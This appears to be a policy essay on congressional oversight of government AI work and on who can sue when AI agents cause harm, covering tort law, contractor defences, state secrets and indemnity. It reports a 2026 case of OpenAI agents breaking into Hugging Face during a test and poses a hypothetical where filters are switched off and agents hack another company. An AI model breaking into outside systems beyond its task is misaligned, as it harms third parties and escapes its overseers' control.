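Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI before the election, and that earlier committees and working groups had produced little beyond basic proposals. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones.

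In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) favours a commission of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and industry, including AI developers. It would deliver its first report within six months. She bases the idea on the commissions that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and after the September 2001 attacks.

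Congress could set up a joint committee by a resolution that does not go to the President. Senators could filibuster that resolution, but the House could create its own select committee by a simple majority. Members of either committee could see classified information without clearances. A commission with subpoena power would normally need a statute, which Trump could veto. Its outside members would also need clearances from the executive branch they were examining.

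Baird's commission would have more expertise and more time to design a permanent regulator. Its questions cover the government's ability to evaluate AI, the duties of developers and users, information sharing and alliances. But her enforcement plan concerns "private sector actors", so the commission might never ask who should regulate the government as a developer unless Congress adds that question.

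A committee is better for examining an existing programme because it can start sooner and take evidence in secret. Congress should choose some members who have no laboratory in their state or district, or the committee could become another supporter of the programme.

### Who could test the model?

Members of Congress could read an evaluation of a frontier model, but few could tell whether the tests were good. Congress had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when the new Republican majority stopped funding it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding that expertise. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and some of its staff have security clearances. But neither GAO nor the inspectors general routinely test frontier models.

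Evaluators could test a large model with relatively little computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. Long tests with many AI agents would need far more chips, but still a tiny fraction of the 100,000 planned for Argonne's Solstice machine. Getting the weights and hiring people who could otherwise work for the developers would be harder than getting the chips.

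CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already has staff who test models, and it could test one from the Department of Energy much as it tests one from OpenAI. But no statute establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked its results could shrink it without asking Congress. Baird points out that its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes standards and is not a regulator. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so it also depends on the developer's consent.

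The June draft would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported, but CAISI's guidelines would have stayed voluntary. For federal projects, Congress could require each department to give CAISI the model weights and earlier test results before every major stage of training. CAISI would send its findings to the department, the relevant committees and GAO on the same day, so that the department could not withhold them.

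The President could still dismiss CAISI's director or tell its staff to use easier tests. GAO would therefore need the right to repeat some of the tests with its own experts.

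## Who can sue when a government programme causes harm?

A company that has lost money in an accident needs a settlement or a court judgment to recover it. It can sue a private developer as it would any other business. It can sue a federal agency only where Congress has waived the government's sovereign immunity. A contractor may escape liability by showing that it did what the government ordered.

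In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached parts of the infrastructure behind its live service, according to a lawsuit summarised in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

A fictional case with similar facts shows how much the defendant's identity matters. A developer in California tests its AI agents' hacking skills. Its managers switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the agents' full ability, and a technician forgets to close an internet connection. The agents break into Larkfield, a company that stores files for other businesses, and Larkfield spends $5 million on repairs.

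### A private developer

Larkfield would probably sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and could cite both the managers' decision and the technician's mistake. California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Larkfield's lawyers would stress the damage to files and machines. California's anti-hacking law also lets a computer's owner claim compensation, but the owner must show that the defendant acted knowingly, which is difficult if nobody told the agents to break in.

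The developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out that defence (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Larkfield would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. The developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, though this is harder to argue after July 2026.

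Hugging Face itself did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

### A contractor working to government specifications

If a federal agency had hired the developer to build and test the agents, Larkfield could bring the same claims, but the contractor would have two more defences. The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three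 conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The duty to warn gives contractors a reason to report problems. The contractor would lose the defence if earlier tests had shown the agents attacking outside computers and it had not reported this.

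The *Boyle* defence would be most useful to the contractor if the agency had approved a test plan that required the filters to be off. It would not cover the open connection, which was not in the plan. The Court gave the example of a government contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. The manufacturer can meet that contract and also add a safety feature that state law requires. The defence might not cover a civilian agency's model at all, because the federal appeals court for California limits it to military equipment.

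In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to widen this protection. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army held Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the bombing, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. Lower courts rejected his claim because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The Supreme Court revived it because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision.

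Plaintiffs can now look for a gap between what the government wanted and what the contractor did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). The open connection would be such a gap.

The other defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a contractor building dikes for the government washed away part of a landowner's property. The contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within its instructions. Lawyers often call this defence "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the contractor shared the government's own immunity. The Trump administration called the phrase "something of an oxymoron" in a brief that Law Dork quoted.

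The Supreme Court agreed in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026. Immigration detainees had accused GEO, which ran their detention centre in Colorado, of forced labour. When the trial judge rejected its *Yearsley* defence, GEO wanted to appeal immediately. The Court ruled that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so GEO had to wait until after the trial to appeal (Mann, *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*). Larkfield could therefore demand documents and question witnesses before the contractor could appeal. Law360's *How Justices GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation* (2026) suggests that the reasoning might also affect *Boyle*.

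If the agency had ordered the contractor to switch off the filters, the contractor would use *Yearsley* to defend that decision. Larkfield would answer that the agency had ordered only a test, so the order did not cover the break-in. It is unclear how courts would apply the defence to an AI system that went beyond its instructions.

### A federal laboratory

If civil servants at a federal laboratory had run the test, Larkfield would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Duty III*, makes the government liable where a private person would be liable under local law. Larkfield would have two years to file a claim with the agency, which would have six months to respond before Larkfield could sue. A judge would hear the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages. Larkfield could not sue the technician personally.

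The act covers negligent or wrongful conduct by government employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so Larkfield would have to identify a person who was at fault. State law sometimes makes private businesses pay for harm from especially dangerous activities even if they were careful, but the Supreme Court ruled out such claims against the government in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), as LSU Law notes. The act also excludes claims that arise abroad. If a federal laboratory had run the OpenAI agents accused of hacking Australian government websites, Australia could not have sued under the act.

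The largest obstacle is the exception for "discretionary functions", which protects the government's policy judgments even when officials abuse their discretion. The text does little to show where the exception ends, as Cass (1987) observed. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court set out two steps for applying it:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or binding policy prescribed what to do, the exception does not apply.
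2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy? Only such choices are protected.

The Berkovitz family's baby caught polio from a vaccine. They could sue because they alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without the safety data its own rules required.

The decision to switch off the filters would probably be protected, because the managers weighed a realistic test against the risk to outsiders. A claim based on the open connection would be stronger. If a binding laboratory procedure required the technician to close it, he had no choice. Without such a rule, the government could argue that it had chosen to leave precautions to its staff, and courts disagree about how far the exception covers simple carelessness. This gives agencies a bad incentive to avoid binding safety rules, since a laboratory with few of them is easier to defend in court.

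The act excludes contractors, which run most national laboratories. At those laboratories, Larkfield would have to sue the operator, such as the University of Chicago's company at Argonne. If the Department of Energy had ordered the filters off, the operator could argue that it had followed a valid order, and the department could argue that the order was a policy judgment. Both defences could succeed, and Larkfield would then bear that part of the loss itself.

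Nearly 1,200 people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada sued the government, and in 1984 a judge found it liable for some of their cancers. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the choices about how to run the tests and warn the public were discretionary. By then, Congress had redirected claims against the testing contractors to the government. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) mentions that law as an example Congress could follow if it wants to protect contractors after *Hencely*. A similar law for AI would prevent victims from suing contractors, the defendants they have the best chance of beating.

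### When the evidence is secret

The government can also keep evidence out of court through the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must review the material personally and claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If so, the judge excludes the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it.

The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued the government after a military plane crashed while testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to release its accident report. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and the families said it described maintenance failures but no real secrets.

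The government can also claim the privilege when the defendant is a company. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. If Larkfield's attackers came from a classified programme, the government could claim the privilege over the agents' logs, the test plan and perhaps the contract. Larkfield might then be unable to prove who left the connection open. The contractor might be unable to prove that it followed orders, and a judge can dismiss a case if secrecy denies the defendant a valid defence.

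### Orders to stop or disclose

Preventing another dangerous test would require an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, rather than compensation for Larkfield. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court for an injunction against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants the court to bar OpenAI from accessing other computers without authorisation, including through its AI agents, and seeks no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

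Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reported. In November, nonprofits sued five companies to freeze advanced AI development (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). None of these plaintiffs could easily bring the same case against a federal laboratory, because a state cannot regulate one and federal courts are stricter about who may sue.

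LASST claims standing, the right to bring a case, because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach, although it was not hacked itself. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot meet this test merely by spending money to oppose a policy.

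Larkfield's repair bill is clearly a concrete injury. Its customers would find it harder to show one if they feared that the agents had copied their files but could not show any misuse. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle people to damages. To get an injunction, Larkfield would have to show that another break-in was likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could sue for money, but not for an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again.

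The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue federal agencies for court orders but not for damages. A judge can set aside a decision that is unlawful or poorly reasoned, as Judge Lin did with one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. The agency must also give the court the record behind its decision, so a suit can make some documents public.

A signed approval for a series of hacking tests might count as a final decision that a court can review, but an engineer's choice to continue a training run probably would not. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs can force an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action, so Larkfield could enforce a statute that ordered the laboratory to publish its test results but could not ask a judge to make the laboratory more careful in general.

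Even a strong case may not produce an order against the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups won limits on Navy sonar exercises that might harm whales. The Navy challenged some of those limits, and the Supreme Court lifted them because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm. The Pentagon could make the same argument for a realistic test of hacking by AI agents.

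### Who pays when the government indemnifies a contractor?

Indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. A contractor indemnified by the government can still lose in court, but the government pays the victim. Two laws allow this for especially dangerous federal work.

| | Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Public Law 85-804 (1958) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Nuclear accidents | Risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear |
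| Who gets it | Energy Department contractors whose work could cause such an accident | Defence and other contractors that an authorised official chooses to protect |
| Limit | $10 billion per accident, as set in 2005, plus inflation | No fixed sum |
| Carelessness | Covered | Covered, but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials |

The Price-Anderson Act protects victims as well as contractors. People exposed to Hanford's radioactive iodine sued DuPont and General Electric, and in 2008 a federal appeals court barred the companies from using the government contractor defence because the act had its own system for such claims. The government covered the companies' costs, but the last claims were not settled until 2015, about 25 years after the first suits.

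The act also weakens contractors' incentive to be careful, because they do not pay the victims of their negligence. In 1988 Congress partly restored that incentive by letting the Department of Energy fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules. Until 2005, Congress exempted several laboratory operators from these fines, including the University of Chicago at Argonne.

Price-Anderson would help Larkfield only if the agents had caused a nuclear accident. But the department's usual laboratory contract reimburses the operator for many other claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct or bad faith by its managers.

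Public Law 85-804 is more flexible. In 1998 the Army used it to indemnify the maker of its anthrax vaccine. An agency could similarly define a model's escape from a test as an unusually hazardous risk. The government would then pay for losses that the contractor's insurance didn't cover. The insurer might still insist on good security, but the contractor would have little of its own money at stake unless its leaders behaved very badly. An agency could preserve more of the contractor's incentive to prevent harm by making it pay, say, the first $50 million of any loss.

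Victims of a catastrophe may be better off under government indemnity than under ordinary liability. A developer that caused $500 billion of damage would go bankrupt, and most victims would get very little. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company only up to the value of its assets.

### The case for immunity

Government officials sometimes have to take risks for the public's benefit. For example, a realistic hacking test might reveal a weakness in the electricity grid before an enemy finds it. If every such test could lead to a trial, officials might avoid useful ones, and a judge would have to decide whether national security justified the danger. Taxpayers would also pay any damages.

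The argument for protecting contractors is similar. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court reasoned that without protection, contractors would refuse to build what the government wanted or raise their prices. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* adds that a contractor who is sued will try to blame the military, so the trial may expose sensitive documents and force commanders to testify about wartime decisions.

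These are good reasons to protect a difficult policy decision, but not to make the victim pay for it. If the whole country benefits from a risky test, it is fairer for taxpayers to share Larkfield's $5 million loss. And a technician's forgetfulness is not a policy decision. But a successful lawsuit would do little to make the laboratory more careful, because a permanent Treasury fund, not the laboratory's budget, pays most awards against the government.

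Congress can compensate people without a court having to judge the original decision. In 1990 it created payments of $50,000 for people who had lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests and developed certain cancers. That was 28 years after the last atmospheric test there. A company like Larkfield could go bankrupt long before Congress passed a similar law for AI.
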